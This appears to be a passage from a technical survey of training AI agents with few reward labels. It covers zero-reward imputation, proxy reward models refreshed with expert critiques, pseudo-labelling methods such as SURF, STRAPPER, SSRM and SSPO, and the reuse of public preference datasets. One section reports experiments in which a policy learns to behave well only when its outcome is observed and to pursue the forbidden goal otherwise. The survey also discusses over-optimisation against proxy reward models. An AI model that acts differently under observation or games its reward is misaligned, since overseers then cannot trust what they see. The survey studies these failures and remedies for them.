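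Giving unlabelled data a reward of zero can work even when most of that data comes from successful attempts. In the multi-task robotics data that Yu and colleagues examined, about 60% of the unlabelled data had succeeded, and the method still worked. On ten tasks in which a robot used camera images to lift and place objects, the average success rate was 60.8% with the labelled data alone, 67.3% when the unlabelled data was added with zero rewards, and 66.4% when it was added with its true rewards.

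Part of the explanation is that the algorithm only needs rewards that show which actions are better. Suppose the office agent succeeds 90% of the time when it checks the calendar first and 60% of the time when it doesn't. With every run labelled, the average rewards are 0.9 and 0.6. If the company labels a random 5% of each kind of run and gives the rest a reward of zero, the averages fall to 0.045 and 0.03, but checking the calendar still earns 1.5 times as much as not checking.

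Giving unlabelled runs a reward of zero fails when labels are more common for some behaviours than for others. If the company labels 4% of the runs with a check and 10% of those without, the average rewards fall from 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.036 and 0.06, and training favours skipping the check. The zeros reduce an action's average reward by (1 − f) × r, where r is its true reward and f is the fraction of its occurrences with labels. All rewards shrink in proportion only when f is the same for every action. Active selection usually makes f uneven, so it combines badly with this method. Weighting each labelled reward by the inverse of its probability of being labelled would restore the original averages.

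The extra data also reduces random error in the algorithm's estimates. In Yu and colleagues' theoretical bound, this error grows with the square of the task's length, while the harm from wrong rewards grows only linearly. A large unlabelled pool can therefore help most on long tasks.

Yu and colleagues tested several mixtures of data on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. Each mixture had 10,000 labelled steps and about a million unlabelled ones, from an expert, mediocre or random policy. The filtered version of the method keeps only the unlabelled steps that seem likely to lead to high reward compared with the labelled ones.

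| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Zeros on the rest | Zeros, filtered | True rewards on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Mediocre | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Mediocre | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Mediocre | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| Random | Mediocre | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
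| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

Zero rewards lowered the score in two of the seven mixtures, for different reasons. When the labelled data came from an expert and the rest from a mediocre policy, true rewards lowered the score just as much, so the wrong labels didn't cause the drop. When the labelled data was mediocre and the rest random, true rewards raised the score to 38.9, but zero rewards lowered it to 9.9. Filtering fixed the problem in both mixtures.

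The largest gains came from unlabelled expert data, and imitation probably explains them better than the rewards do. An offline algorithm that stays close to the recorded behaviour will partly copy an expert, whatever rewards are assigned to the expert's steps. Expert runs are therefore useful even with the wrong labels, but a developer can't expect the same from ordinary runs.

Zeros also beat a learned reward model in many of these tests. In the mazes, policies scored 82.7 and 33.1 with zeros, and 0.0 with the reward model. Yu and colleagues explain that a zero can only understate an action's reward, but a reward model can also overstate it, and the policy then learns to favour the overrated actions. The reward model had also learned from very little data. But on a door-closing task, the reward model led to 99.3% success, compared with 12.3% for unfiltered zeros. Konyushkova and colleagues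 also got good results with reward models, although their best model trained on step marks also relied on zeros for the unlabelled episodes. All of this evidence comes from simulated robots with programmed rewards, so it is a weak guide to how an office agent would perform.

### Refreshing the reward model with written judgements

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied live training, in which the policy keeps producing new work and people could judge some of it. They used two writing tasks whose outputs no program can check. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and wrote a plan for the best first experiment.

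The "expert" in both tasks was a stronger language model, not a person. Claude Opus 4.1 judged the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 judged the plans. Each model critiqued each piece in detail and then scored it out of 100. A cheaper judge, which Ye and Benton call the proxy reward model, supplied the rewards during training. They built it from the same model as the policy.

Their basic procedure is to train the policy against the proxy until the expert's scores stop improving and begin to fall, a sign of over-optimisation. They then pause training, have the expert judge new samples from the current policy, and update the proxy with those judgements before resuming. Stopping in time matters because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse.

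They measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered. The gap runs from the untrained policy to one trained directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 judgements:

gap recovered = (expert score after training − starting score) / (score with direct expert training − starting score)

Direct training raised the expert's score by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans, so recovering 80% of the gap on stories means gaining about 31 points.

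| How the proxy learned from the expert | Stories, Qwen3-8B | Research plans, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| It used the expert's grading prompt but none of its judgements | 8% | 39% |
| A grading guide in its prompt summarised the expert's judgements | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on a smaller set of critiques and scores | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
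| Fine-tuning on a larger set of critiques and scores | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

The grading guide did no better than the plain prompt on the plans. It helped with the stories, but nearly all the improvement came in the first round. Putting a few complete examples of the expert's grading in the prompt helped little, except when each story topic had its own examples. Those topic-specific examples recovered about 35% of the gap with some 5,000 judgements.

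Fine-tuning the proxy's weights worked much better, but it needed a large first batch. A small number of critiques reduced the proxy's agreement with the expert on stories. The smallest fine-tuning run began with 3,000 judgements and added 1,500 per update. Going by the reported savings, closing 80% of the gap on stories took roughly 7,500 judgements, and closing all of it took about 50,000. Even 7,500 judgements, though far fewer than direct training needs, is fifteen times the company's budget of 500 labels. At the 7.5 minutes the company's annotator needs per office run, that many would take about 940 hours.

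The fine-tuned proxies were robust enough that Ye and Benton updated them at fixed intervals instead of waiting for signs of over-optimisation. The updates still mattered. When they restarted the story policy's training with proxies from different rounds, the second- and third-round proxies recovered the full gap, but the first-round proxy, which had learned only from the untrained policy's stories, did not.

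The written critiques also mattered. Ye and Benton trained another proxy to predict only the expert's numerical scores, using as many judgements as the largest fine-tuning run on stories. The policy over-optimised against it within 200 training steps in every round. A proxy trained on the critiques without the scores did as well as one trained on both, so human experts may be able to skip the scores.

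Ye and Benton found that choosing which samples the expert judged, by either of two rules, improved the proxy's agreement with the expert no more than random selection did. The judged samples were used to write a grading prompt for the proxy. One rule chose samples on which the proxy's repeated grades varied most, and the other chose samples on which proxy and expert disagreed most. Results differed more between two prompts written from the same samples than between the selection rules' averages. The test covered only prompts with a handful of examples, so it is weak evidence about selection for fine-tuning.

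To predict whether a proxy would be useful, they measured its advantage correlation with the expert. An attempt's advantage is how far its score is above or below the average for attempts at the same task. Suppose the expert gives four stories on one topic 60, 50, 40 and 30, and the proxy gives them 80, 70, 75 and 55. The expert's advantages are 15, 5, −5 and −15, and the proxy's are 10, 0, 5 and −15, so their correlation is 0.84. The measure is the average of these correlations over many topics. It ignores whether the proxy's scores are higher or lower overall than the expert's, which is appropriate because the training algorithm only compares attempts at the same task.

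In theory, a small training step against a proxy with a positive correlation should raise the expert's score, but the score sometimes fell, partly because stories could suddenly become incoherent or far too long. The measure was better at ranking proxies made in similar ways. A clean estimate took on the order of 1,000 expert judgements, twice what the company can afford in total.

This is why the experiments with grading prompts used most of the expert's labels to measure the proxy and the policy, and only a few to teach the proxy. For the stories, writing a guide used 10 judged samples, choosing between candidate guides used another 800, and checking for over-optimisation used 100 more after every 50 training steps.

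Ye and Benton ran only one or two random seeds for each method, and runs with identical data sometimes differed considerably. The 80% and 100% figures are therefore rough, although the difference between prompting and fine-tuning is probably too large to be due to chance. They also set the top of the gap by hand, at the point where direct training began to produce repetitive work. A larger uncertainty is whether human experts would give the same result. They would apply different standards and get tired, whereas a language model applies one prompt to every sample. Another model's critiques may also be easier for a language-model proxy to imitate than a person's.

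### Policies that can tell when someone is judging

All these methods assume that a policy behaves the same way whether or not a run will get a label. That assumption can fail if the policy can tell which runs people will judge. For example, the office agent might recognise a test office by its dummy calendar and learn to be careful only there.

An experiment in *Gradient Routing* (2024) produced this behaviour in an agent that moves around a five-by-five grid with two goal squares, Diamond and Ghost. Reaching either one ends the episode, and the developer wants the agent to choose Diamond. Each square also has a marker, visible to the agent, that shows whether the developer will learn which goal the agent reached there.

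The simplest training rule gave a reward of −1 for reaching Ghost when the developer could see it, and +1 for reaching a goal in every other case. The policy learned to avoid Ghost under oversight and to head for a nearby Ghost otherwise, which was the best strategy under these rewards. Each step of delay multiplied the reward by 0.97, so an unobserved Ghost two squares away was worth more (0.94) than a Diamond five squares away (0.86).

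Giving unobserved endings a reward of zero would remove that incentive but create another. The agent would gain nothing from reaching a Diamond unobserved, so it would learn to finish only where the developer was watching.

Discarding the unobserved episodes also failed. Every remaining episode ended on an observed square, so the policy got no training on how to finish anywhere else and never learned the task. Lack of data wasn't the main reason, because the policy eventually learned when the experimenters trained it on the same number of episodes with every ending observed.

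Gradient routing changes which part of the network learns from each episode. The policy contains two subnetworks and a gate that mixes their outputs. If the developer observes the agent reaching Diamond, that episode trains only the Diamond subnetwork, and observed Ghost episodes train only the Ghost subnetwork. Unobserved episodes update the whole network. After training, the developer uses the Diamond subnetwork alone. With 5% oversight, this policy did about as well as the other methods with six times as much, and it still had some success at 1%.

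In a published critique, researchers reran the experiment and found a much simpler remedy. Under the simplest training rule, the policy first improved and then got worse as it learned to exploit the unobserved squares. The researchers set aside some of the observed episodes, tested the policy on them during training, and kept the version that scored best. This mostly matched gradient routing but did slightly worse at 1% oversight. The result is somewhat surprising, because a policy that behaves well only under observation should also do well on held-out observed episodes. Stopping early probably helped because the policy had not yet fully learned to treat observed and unobserved episodes differently. It might not help when a policy can tell them apart from the start.

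The critique also proposed comparing gradient routing with a reward model trained on the observed episodes and applied to the rest. This is the obvious comparison because Christiano and colleagues used that approach, but neither the original experiment nor the rerun included it. *Gradient Routing* calls its setting simplistic and notes that the method works only if the policy still behaves coherently after the developer removes part of the network.

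The company can avoid much of this hazard by waiting until runs have finished and then choosing at random which ones to label. The agent then can't tell from anything in a run whether it will be labelled. This fails if all the labels come from a recognisable test office, or if the agent can affect whether a person looks, for instance by asking for help.

In 2024, Parisi and colleagues formalised situations like these as the monitored Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent's actions change the state of its environment and earn rewards. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) explains that the monitored version adds a second process, the monitor, with its own states, actions and rewards. At each step, the monitor gives the agent either a number or a symbol meaning "unobservable".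 Rewards the agent can't see still count towards its goal, so an unseen failure matters as much as a seen one.

The agent can sometimes act to reveal the reward, for example by pressing a button or working in an area with sensors (*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, 2025). The monitor's own reward represents any penalty for doing this. For the office agent, the penalty could reflect the time the employee spends on each review it requests.

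Optimistic exploration, a common approach that assumes anything untried is valuable until experience shows otherwise, doesn't work when most trajectories have no label. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) illustrates this with a small coin nearby, a large coin farther away, and a button that gives no reward but makes the coins' values visible. Until it presses the button, an optimistic agent has no evidence that the large coin is worth more, so it keeps taking the nearer one and can't learn the better policy.

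When an agent sees only some of its rewards, Parisi and colleagues learn a reward model from the visible ones and use its estimates for the rest. This fails if no action ever reveals a particular reward, because the agent's experience is then the same whether that reward is high or low. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* therefore uses minimax-optimality as the standard for such cases, meaning that the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result.

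## Using unlabelled trajectories to improve the reward model

A reward model can learn from the company's 9,500 unlabelled runs as well as score them for the policy. In a simple version of this, Konyushkova and colleagues added unlabelled episodes to their reward model's training data and marked them zero throughout. In most other methods, the reward model fills in the missing labels.

### How a model can learn from its own labels

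Pseudo-labelling was already common in image and text classification. For preferences, it works as follows:

1. Train a reward model on the pairs that people have labelled.
2. Have the model predict which attempt people would prefer in each unlabelled pair.
3. Keep the predictions whose probability is above a chosen threshold and discard the rest.
4. Train the reward model again on the human labels and the kept predictions together, then stop or return to step 2.

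A reward model can learn from its own predictions, called pseudo-labels, if it keeps only some of them. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, note that a model retrained on all of its pseudo-labels performs the same as before.

Retraining the reward model on only its confident labels can help when several features of good behaviour occur together. Suppose the model learned from the labelled pairs that a run is better when the agent opens the guest list before writing its email. In the unlabelled data, runs that do this also tend to end on a screen that shows every guest as notified. The model labels those runs confidently because the agent opened the guest list, and retraining on them teaches it that the final screen is a good sign too. It can then use that screen to judge a run in which the agent typed the addresses from memory.

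Unlabelled runs show which features go together, but they contain no new information about what people want. If employees dislike notices that arrive at night and no labelled pair includes one, adding unlabelled runs won't reveal this. Retraining can also teach the model to reward a feature that accompanies good behaviour but doesn't matter to anyone.

### Confident pseudo-labels for robot control

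Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, added pseudo-labels to PEBBLE, the method that rescores its stored experience after every update of the reward model. Their loss has one term for human labels and one for pseudo-labels:

loss = L(labelled pair, teacher's choice) + λ × L(unlabelled pair, model's choice)

L is the usual preference loss. The second term counts only if the model gives its choice a probability above a threshold τ. Park and colleagues set λ to 1 and put four times as many unlabelled pairs as labelled ones in each training batch, because many unlabelled pairs don't meet the threshold. They had the teacher label the pairs on which three reward models disagreed most, and drew the unlabelled pairs at random from stored experience. They drew ten unlabelled pairs for each labelled pair, or a hundred when the total budget was below 1,000 labels.

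The threshold τ was 0.99 on most tasks and 0.999 on three. In the Bradley-Terry model, a probability above τ requires a difference in total reward of more than ln(τ / (1 − τ)).

| Threshold | Difference in total reward | Average difference per step in a 50-step clip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.14 |

The two attempts at the meeting task, with totals of 3.0 and 2.0, would fail all of these thresholds. But SURF's step rewards can range from −1 to 1, so an average difference of 0.09 per step is small. A slight error in the reward can produce a very confident prediction if it is in the same direction at every step.

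This may partly explain why a low threshold hurt. On a simulated walking task with 100 answers from the teacher, thresholds of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999 gave similar results, but 0.95 did worse. Park and colleagues suggest that 0.95, a typical value in image classification, is too low for preferences because there are only two possible answers.

A high threshold limits how much each pseudo-label can adjust the model, because a label that agrees with a confident prediction has little effect. At a threshold of 0.99, a pseudo-label has a strength of at most 0.01. The human label that agreed with a prediction of 0.73 in the meeting example had as much effect as 27 such pseudo-labels. Pseudo-labels therefore help only if a great many are used, or if the pair is changed so that the model is less certain about it.

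In temporal cropping, Park and colleagues start with two 60-step clips, pick a random length between 45 and 55 steps, and cut both clips to that length at separately chosen starting points. Both clips need the same length because the model adds up the rewards, and a longer clip would have more steps to add. The cropped pair keeps the label of the full pair. The method crops pairs with human labels as well, so a single human label can produce more than 1,400 training examples, although they overlap heavily.

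Park and colleagues tested SURF on six tasks with a simulated robot arm, using a scripted teacher that never makes mistakes. With equal numbers of answers from the teacher, SURF beat PEBBLE on all six tasks and matched training on the true reward on four. On Window Open, one of those four, SURF needed 400 answers, and PEBBLE did much worse with the same number. PEBBLE needed 2,500 answers to reach that level, but this figure comes from the PEBBLE paper rather than a new run under SURF's settings, so the sixfold reduction is approximate.

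Pseudo-labels and cropping each helped alone, and they worked best together. On the walking task, SURF's advantage over PEBBLE was largest with only 50 or 100 answers. Using seven unlabelled pairs for every labelled pair in each batch slightly reduced performance, which Park and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the unlabelled data.

### When a small change reverses the preference

Cropping assumes that a slightly altered clip should have the same label. Consistency training relies on a similar assumption, and penalises the model when its predictions for two altered versions of the same input differ. This works well for images, since a slightly shifted photograph of a cat still shows a cat.

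Kang, He and colleagues (2023) argue in *STRAPPER* that a small change in a trajectory can reverse people's preferences, a problem they call the similarity trap. In their example, one car drives in a straight line and another swerves but avoids pedestrians. People prefer the first car until it fails to avoid a pedestrian, and then they prefer the second, although only one moment of the drive has changed. The same problem could easily arise with an office agent, because two runs may match for 40 steps and then differ in a single click, on "Send update" or on "Cancel event".

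Kang and colleagues added four semi-supervised methods to PEBBLE. One used only pseudo-labels, and the other three used consistency training, which altered the robot's readings by up to 0.5%. All four improved results on two walking tasks, where consistency training did about as well as pseudo-labels or better. On two tasks with a robot arm, Window Open and Button Press, the consistency methods did badly. Kang and colleagues suggest that small differences matter more there because handling objects requires precision. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how often a small change reversed the teacher's preference on either kind of task.

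In *Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Huang and Sun (2025) used consistency training to estimate missing rewards in Atari games and robotic manipulation, and got higher scores than with purely supervised methods. However, their labels were occasional rewards that the environment gave for single steps, so their model never had to compare two nearly identical clips.

Kang and colleagues' remedy is peer regularisation, which subtracts a second loss:

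loss = L(pair, its own label) − L(random pair, label of another random pair)

A label from an unrelated pair contains no information about this one, so the subtraction penalises a model that fits such labels. For example, when the labels are split evenly between the first and the second clip, the expected loss for a pair is −½ × (R(preferred) − R(other)), where R is the total reward that the model gives to each clip. Widening the difference always reduces this loss, so training moves the model towards probabilities near 0 or 1.

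The formula also shows why the method tolerates random mistakes. Under the ordinary loss, a wrong label that contradicts a confident prediction outweighs many right ones. With peer regularisation, every label has the same strength, one half, so if 10% of the labels are wrong at random, the other 90% outweigh them. The method can't correct a mistake that most labels share, and it makes the model more confident of it.

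On four robot-arm tasks, STRAPPER matched or beat SURF. On the walking tasks, peer regularisation lowered the results, though on one of them STRAPPER was steadier than PEBBLE and the other semi-supervised methods when the scripted teacher gave unreliable answers. Each result averages only three runs. Before using STRAPPER, a developer would have to know how often small differences between trajectories decide the preference. In office work, small differences probably decide it fairly often, because one click can cancel a meeting.

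### Using unlabelled runs without pseudo-labels

A pseudo-label records which clip the model scored higher but not by how much. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2023), in *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, object to discarding this margin and instead use the unlabelled trajectories in two extra loss terms.

One of these terms treats any trajectory that people have not yet judged as one they would prefer. It compares the rewards that the model gives to each step of an unlabelled trajectory with its rewards for a labelled pair of clips. The loss is zero if the unlabelled trajectory's rewards are closer to the preferred clip's than to the rejected clip's by at least a set margin. If the distance is 5 to the preferred clip and 3 to the rejected one, and the margin is 1, the loss is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3. Training then moves the unlabelled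 trajectory's rewards towards those of the preferred clip.

Yu and colleagues assumed the opposite and gave every unlabelled step the lowest possible reward. Verma and colleagues' assumption is clearly wrong early in training, when the agent fails most of the time, but becomes less wrong as the policy improves.

Their other loss term doesn't require guessing preferences. The reward network turns each state into a list of numbers before it computes a reward. This term trains the network to make the squared distance between two states' lists match the number of actions between those states in recent trajectories. For example, the lists for two screens that are eight actions apart should have a squared distance of 8. This encourages the network to represent similar-looking screens differently if they belong to distant stages of the task.

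Verma and colleagues added both terms to PEBBLE and tested them with a scripted teacher. On a four-legged walking task with 1,000 answers, PEBBLE scored about 400, while their method scored about 980, matching training on the true reward. On a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, their method reached almost 100% success with 10,000 answers. Adding either term alone also beat PEBBLE. They report that SURF reached only about 75% on the sweeping task, but they took that figure from SURF's published results and did not rerun the method. It is hard to tell from only two tasks how far the optimistic assumption can be trusted.

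### Self-training on language-model preferences

SSRM (He et al.) applies the pseudo-labelling loop to language models. Its reward model reads a prompt and two responses, then predicts the letter of the better response. SSRM trains this model on a small labelled set, uses it to label the remaining pairs, keeps labels with a probability of at least 0.8, and trains again. Each of the three rounds starts from the original language model, because repeated training on the same data tends to cause overfitting. The restarted model also hasn't yet fitted the pseudo-labels, so they can change it much more than SURF's pseudo-labels change its reward model.

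In the main experiments, He and colleagues used about 700,000 pairs from eight public datasets and hid most of the labels. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons on which random guessing would score about 50%. Llama3-8B and Gemma-2B are open models with 8 billion and 2 billion parameters.

| Training data | Llama3-8B, 1/16 of labels | Gemma-2B, 1/4 of labels |
|---|---|---|
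| Labelled part only | 68.8% | 52.4% |
| After one round of pseudo-labels | 79.0% | 55.3% |
| After two rounds | 82.8% | 62.2% |
| After three rounds | 84.2% | 62.5% |
| All the original labels | 86.2% | 65.8% |

These results include both baselines that Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016. Pseudo-labels closed 88% of the gap between them for Llama3-8B and 76% for Gemma-2B. Llama3-8B trained in the ordinary way on a quarter of the labels scored 83.7%, and SSRM scored slightly higher with a quarter of that number.

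The better reward model also led to a better policy. He and colleagues used Gemma-2B reward models from before and after self-training to label the same data, then trained a policy on each set of labels. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10, the policy scored 1.76 with labels from the earlier reward model and 2.29 with labels from the self-trained one. Both scores are low, partly because the policy started as a language model that had not learned to follow instructions.

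SSRM's threshold of 0.8 is far below the 0.95 that hurt SURF. The lower threshold seems to have been safe for SSRM because Gemma-2B was underconfident after its first training, meaning its predictions were right more often than their probabilities implied. The right threshold depends on how well a model's probabilities match its accuracy, so a developer can't simply copy one from another project.

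SSRM also needed many labels to start with. Even one-sixteenth of the data was 43,750 pairs, almost 90 times the company's 500 labels. He et al. warn that a model trained on very few labels may produce poor pseudo-labels and spread its errors through later rounds.

### Labelling single responses

Pairs of responses to the same prompt are less common than single responses, which companies often collect as examples for fine-tuning. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, extend pseudo-labelling to these with a method called SSPO. It trains a policy on a small set of preference pairs and a large set of single responses, with no separate reward model. The reward of a response is based on how probable the policy finds its words:

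reward = β × ln(probability of the response) / number of tokens

Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model produces. With β set to 10, a response whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.5 gets a reward of −6.9, and one with a typical probability of 0.4 gets −9.2. Training on the preference pairs widens the reward gap between preferred and rejected responses.

SSPO then looks for a reward threshold δ that separates good responses from bad ones. It computes the rewards of all the responses in the labelled pairs, places a small bell curve around each one, and adds up the curves to get a smooth distribution for preferred responses and another for rejected ones. Statisticians call this kernel density estimation. The best threshold is the one with the smallest expected error:

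error(δ) = ½ × (share of preferred responses below δ) + ½ × (share of rejected responses above δ)

The halves reflect the assumption that the single responses are equally likely to be good or bad. Training makes responses above the threshold more probable and those below it less probable. Because the rewards change as the policy learns, SSPO recomputes the threshold on every batch and keeps a running average.

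The pseudo-labels are poor at first, so SSPO begins with all the weight on the human pairs. That weight then shrinks exponentially towards a floor equal to the pairs' share of the data, which was 2.9% in the main experiment, with 611 pairs and 20,786 single responses. The schedule made little difference to Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, which scored 26.7% with the schedule and 26.0% when both kinds of data had equal weight throughout.

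These scores are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares responses, with a correction for length. The 611 pairs were 1% of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. With Mistral-7B, SSPO using 1% of the pairs beat six other methods that used 10%, the best of which scored 19.1%. Lee and colleagues emphasise this comparison, but with Llama3-8B, SSPO scored 14.8% using 1% of the pairs, below the 16.7% that the best other method scored using 10%.

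A comparison in Lee and colleagues' appendix also changes what the Mistral-7B result means. For this comparison, they combined DPO on the preference pairs with ordinary fine-tuning on the same single responses, which teaches the policy to imitate all of those responses, good or bad.

| Method, Mistral-7B | 1% of the pairs | 10% of the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the pairs alone | 17.0% | 18.0% |
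| DPO plus imitation of the single responses | 26.5% | 29.5% |
| SSPO | 26.7% | 30.0% |

Imitation alone accounts for nearly all of SSPO's advantage over DPO. Lee and colleagues attribute the remaining 0.2 to 0.5 points to preferences hidden in the single responses, but a difference that small is weak evidence. The extra examples, like the expert recordings that Yu and colleagues added to their robot data, were useful mainly because they were good to copy.

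A smaller experiment by Lee and colleagues is also less convincing than it looks. They trained a model to prefer the shortest of ten words over the longest, and reversed some of the labels. With ten pairs, half of them reversed, SSPO was right 75.7% of the time, compared with 59.4% for the best alternatives. They present this as robustness to noise. But labels that are wrong half the time carry no information about which word is better, so the accuracy must have come from somewhere else, such as the model's initial tendencies or the unpaired data.

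### How much SSPO's theorem guarantees

Lee and colleagues support the threshold with a theorem. Let n be the number of labelled pairs, and let the mean rewards of preferred and rejected responses be μ_w and μ_l, with spreads σ_w and σ_l. Suppose a threshold lies t₁ above μ_l and t₂ below μ_w. With a probability of at least 1 − α, it separates all the preferred responses in the labelled pairs from all the rejected ones, provided that

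n × [exp(−t₁² / 2σ_l²) + exp(−t₂² / 2σ_w²)] ≤ α

The proof limits the chance that any one response falls on the wrong side, then adds up these chances over all the responses. Putting in realistic numbers shows how strict the condition is. Take 600 pairs, a 5% chance of failure and equal spreads σ, with the threshold halfway between the means, so that t₁ and t₂ both equal t. The condition becomes

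1,200 × exp(−t² / 2σ²) ≤ 0.05

This requires t to be at least √(2 ln 24,000) = 4.5 standard deviations, so the two means must be about nine standard deviations apart.

Reward models don't come close to separating preferred and rejected responses by nine standard deviations. If a model picks the preferred response in 75% of pairs, and the two groups' rewards follow independent normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the difference between two rewards has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. The group means are then 0.67 × √2 = 0.95 standard deviations apart. If some prompts raise or lower the rewards of both responses together, the gap is smaller still. At a gap of 0.95, even the best threshold misclassifies about 32% of responses. At a gap of nine, the model would misjudge fewer than one pair in a billion, so a semi-supervised method would be unnecessary.

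More labels make the condition harder to meet, because a single misplaced response breaks the separation. With all 61,135 pairs in UltraFeedback, the means would have to be almost 11 standard deviations apart. The theorem also covers only the labelled responses, while SSPO applies the threshold to single responses from a different dataset. It gives a reason to use a threshold but doesn't guarantee that the pseudo-labels are right. Lee and colleagues call it a conceptual foundation, and SSPO's practical rule for choosing the threshold doesn't need perfect separation.

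### Errors that confirm themselves

Confidence filtering removes errors only where the model is unsure. Suppose people at the company label 40 pairs of office runs, and in 38 of them the better run happens to end with the longer report. A reward model that relies on length will give the run with the longer report a 0.95 probability of being better. If the company then uses the model to label 1,000 more pairs and keeps every label with a probability above 0.9, it will also keep the wrong labels on pairs where the worse run has the longer report.

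| Pairs in the unlabelled pool | Number | Probability of the model's choice | Labels kept | Kept labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The better run has the longer report | 500 | 0.95 | 500 | 500 |
| The better run has the shorter report | 300 | 0.95 | 300 | 0 |
| The reports are equally long | 200 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The model's confidence in the kept labels is 95%, but only 62.5% of them are correct. Filtering removed the 200 pairs in which length didn't favour either report, and kept all 300 wrong labels that came from relying on length. The longer report is now preferred in 838 of the 840 training pairs, so retraining raises the model's confidence that the longer report is better from 95% to 99.8%.

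He and colleagues' results may include a real case. PairRM, a small model built for comparing responses, went through three rounds of self-training without any new human labels. Its average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 58.0% to 70.1%, but its accuracy on the hard chat comparisons fell from 53.3% to 43.0%, which is worse than guessing. He and colleagues say these comparisons tend to favour simpler answers, while the ordinary chat comparisons favour longer ones. They blame this conflict for Gemma-2B's poor results on the hard comparisons, and it may explain PairRM's decline too.

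Such a bias can also come from training on the original labels, and self-training can sometimes reduce it. Gemma-2B dropped from 50.0% to 36.0% on the hard comparisons after training on the original labels, and three rounds of pseudo-labels left it at 35.7%. Llama3-8B fell to 40.8% after its first training but rose to 59.2% with pseudo-labels. He et al. think that a larger model has enough capacity to learn both kinds of comparison.

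The company could detect the problem by having people check a random sample of the kept labels. In a sample of 50, they would find about 19 errors, whereas the model's confidence implies two or three. Correcting the model takes more care because the pseudo-labels outnumber the human ones by 20 to 1. Suppose people label ten more pairs, and the shorter report wins in all of them. If the company adds these to the training set, the longer report still wins in 838 of 850 pairs, or 98.6%. If it discards the pseudo-labels and retrains on human labels alone, the longer report wins in 38 of 50, or 76%, which is too low for any label based on length to pass the 0.9 threshold.

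## Reusing trajectories that were labelled earlier

Before the company pays for more labels, it can look for existing judgements. Its support staff may have marked last year's runs as resolved or unresolved, and researchers have published tens of millions of preference pairs for language models. These labels are almost free, but the people or models that produced them did so for another purpose, often under different instructions, and were judging an older system.

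### Who gave the labels

Models labelled most public preference data, although the term suggests that a person stated the preference. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs, called SynPref-40M, from more than 40 public sources. All the pairs with original human labels went into the early part of the project, which started with 80,000 pairs and then added fewer than a million, so people had labelled less than 3% of the collection. More than 99% of the pairs also contained prompts or responses written by language models.

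Among the best-known datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") and Nvidia's HelpSteer3 contain preferences from human annotators, while UltraFeedback contains ratings from GPT-4. Papers are sometimes unclear about who did the labelling. Lee and colleagues describe SSPO's labelled pairs as human-annotated, but the pairs came from UltraFeedback. SSPO's results are therefore evidence about extending GPT-4's judgements rather than people's.

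In robotics, a program often supplies the labels, as the simulator did for Konyushkova and colleagues. When people have to label robot videos, they can draw a curve that is higher at moments that deserve more reward, a method called reward sketching. The exact heights aren't reliable, so the reward model learns only which moments deserve more reward than others.

| Existing data | What produced the behaviour | Who or what labelled it |
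|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF and HelpSteer3 | Language models | Human annotators |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | GPT-4 |
| SynPref-40M | Mostly language models | Mostly models, before people and models rechecked part of it |
| Konyushkova and colleagues' robot-arm episodes | Scripted, random and trained policies, and human demonstrators | The simulator |
| The company's old runs | An earlier version of the agent | Support staff |

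### Preparing an old dataset

For each source, the company should record who or what labelled the data, under which instructions, and what the licence allows. Liu and colleagues took only data whose terms permitted redistribution, and they keep a file listing each source and its licence. They also used a language model to scan for personal information. It flagged about 28,000 pairs, or 0.07%, and rated 1,478 of them highly sensitive. The share would be far higher in office logs, which contain many names and addresses.

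The next step is to remove any training data that also appears in the tests. Suppose a reward model is right on 70% of new comparisons, but 200 of the 1,000 comparisons in its test were also in its training data. If it has memorised those 200, it will score 76%. Liu and colleagues removed every pair that shared a run of 13 words with the opening prompt of a benchmark item. Manual inspection found that about 23% of the flagged pairs were false alarms. They later looked for matches as short as five words, in the responses as well as the prompts, and had a language model review them. They found no further contamination, though word matching can easily miss a paraphrased test question.

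Their script had already been used to clean other preference datasets of overlap with RewardBench, the benchmark used to measure SSRM. High RewardBench scores are suspect for other reasons too. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that those scoring over 90 on RewardBench often did no better on seven newer benchmarks than those scoring about 80. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared the same base model or had very similar training data. This doesn't prove contamination, because developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without training on its questions.

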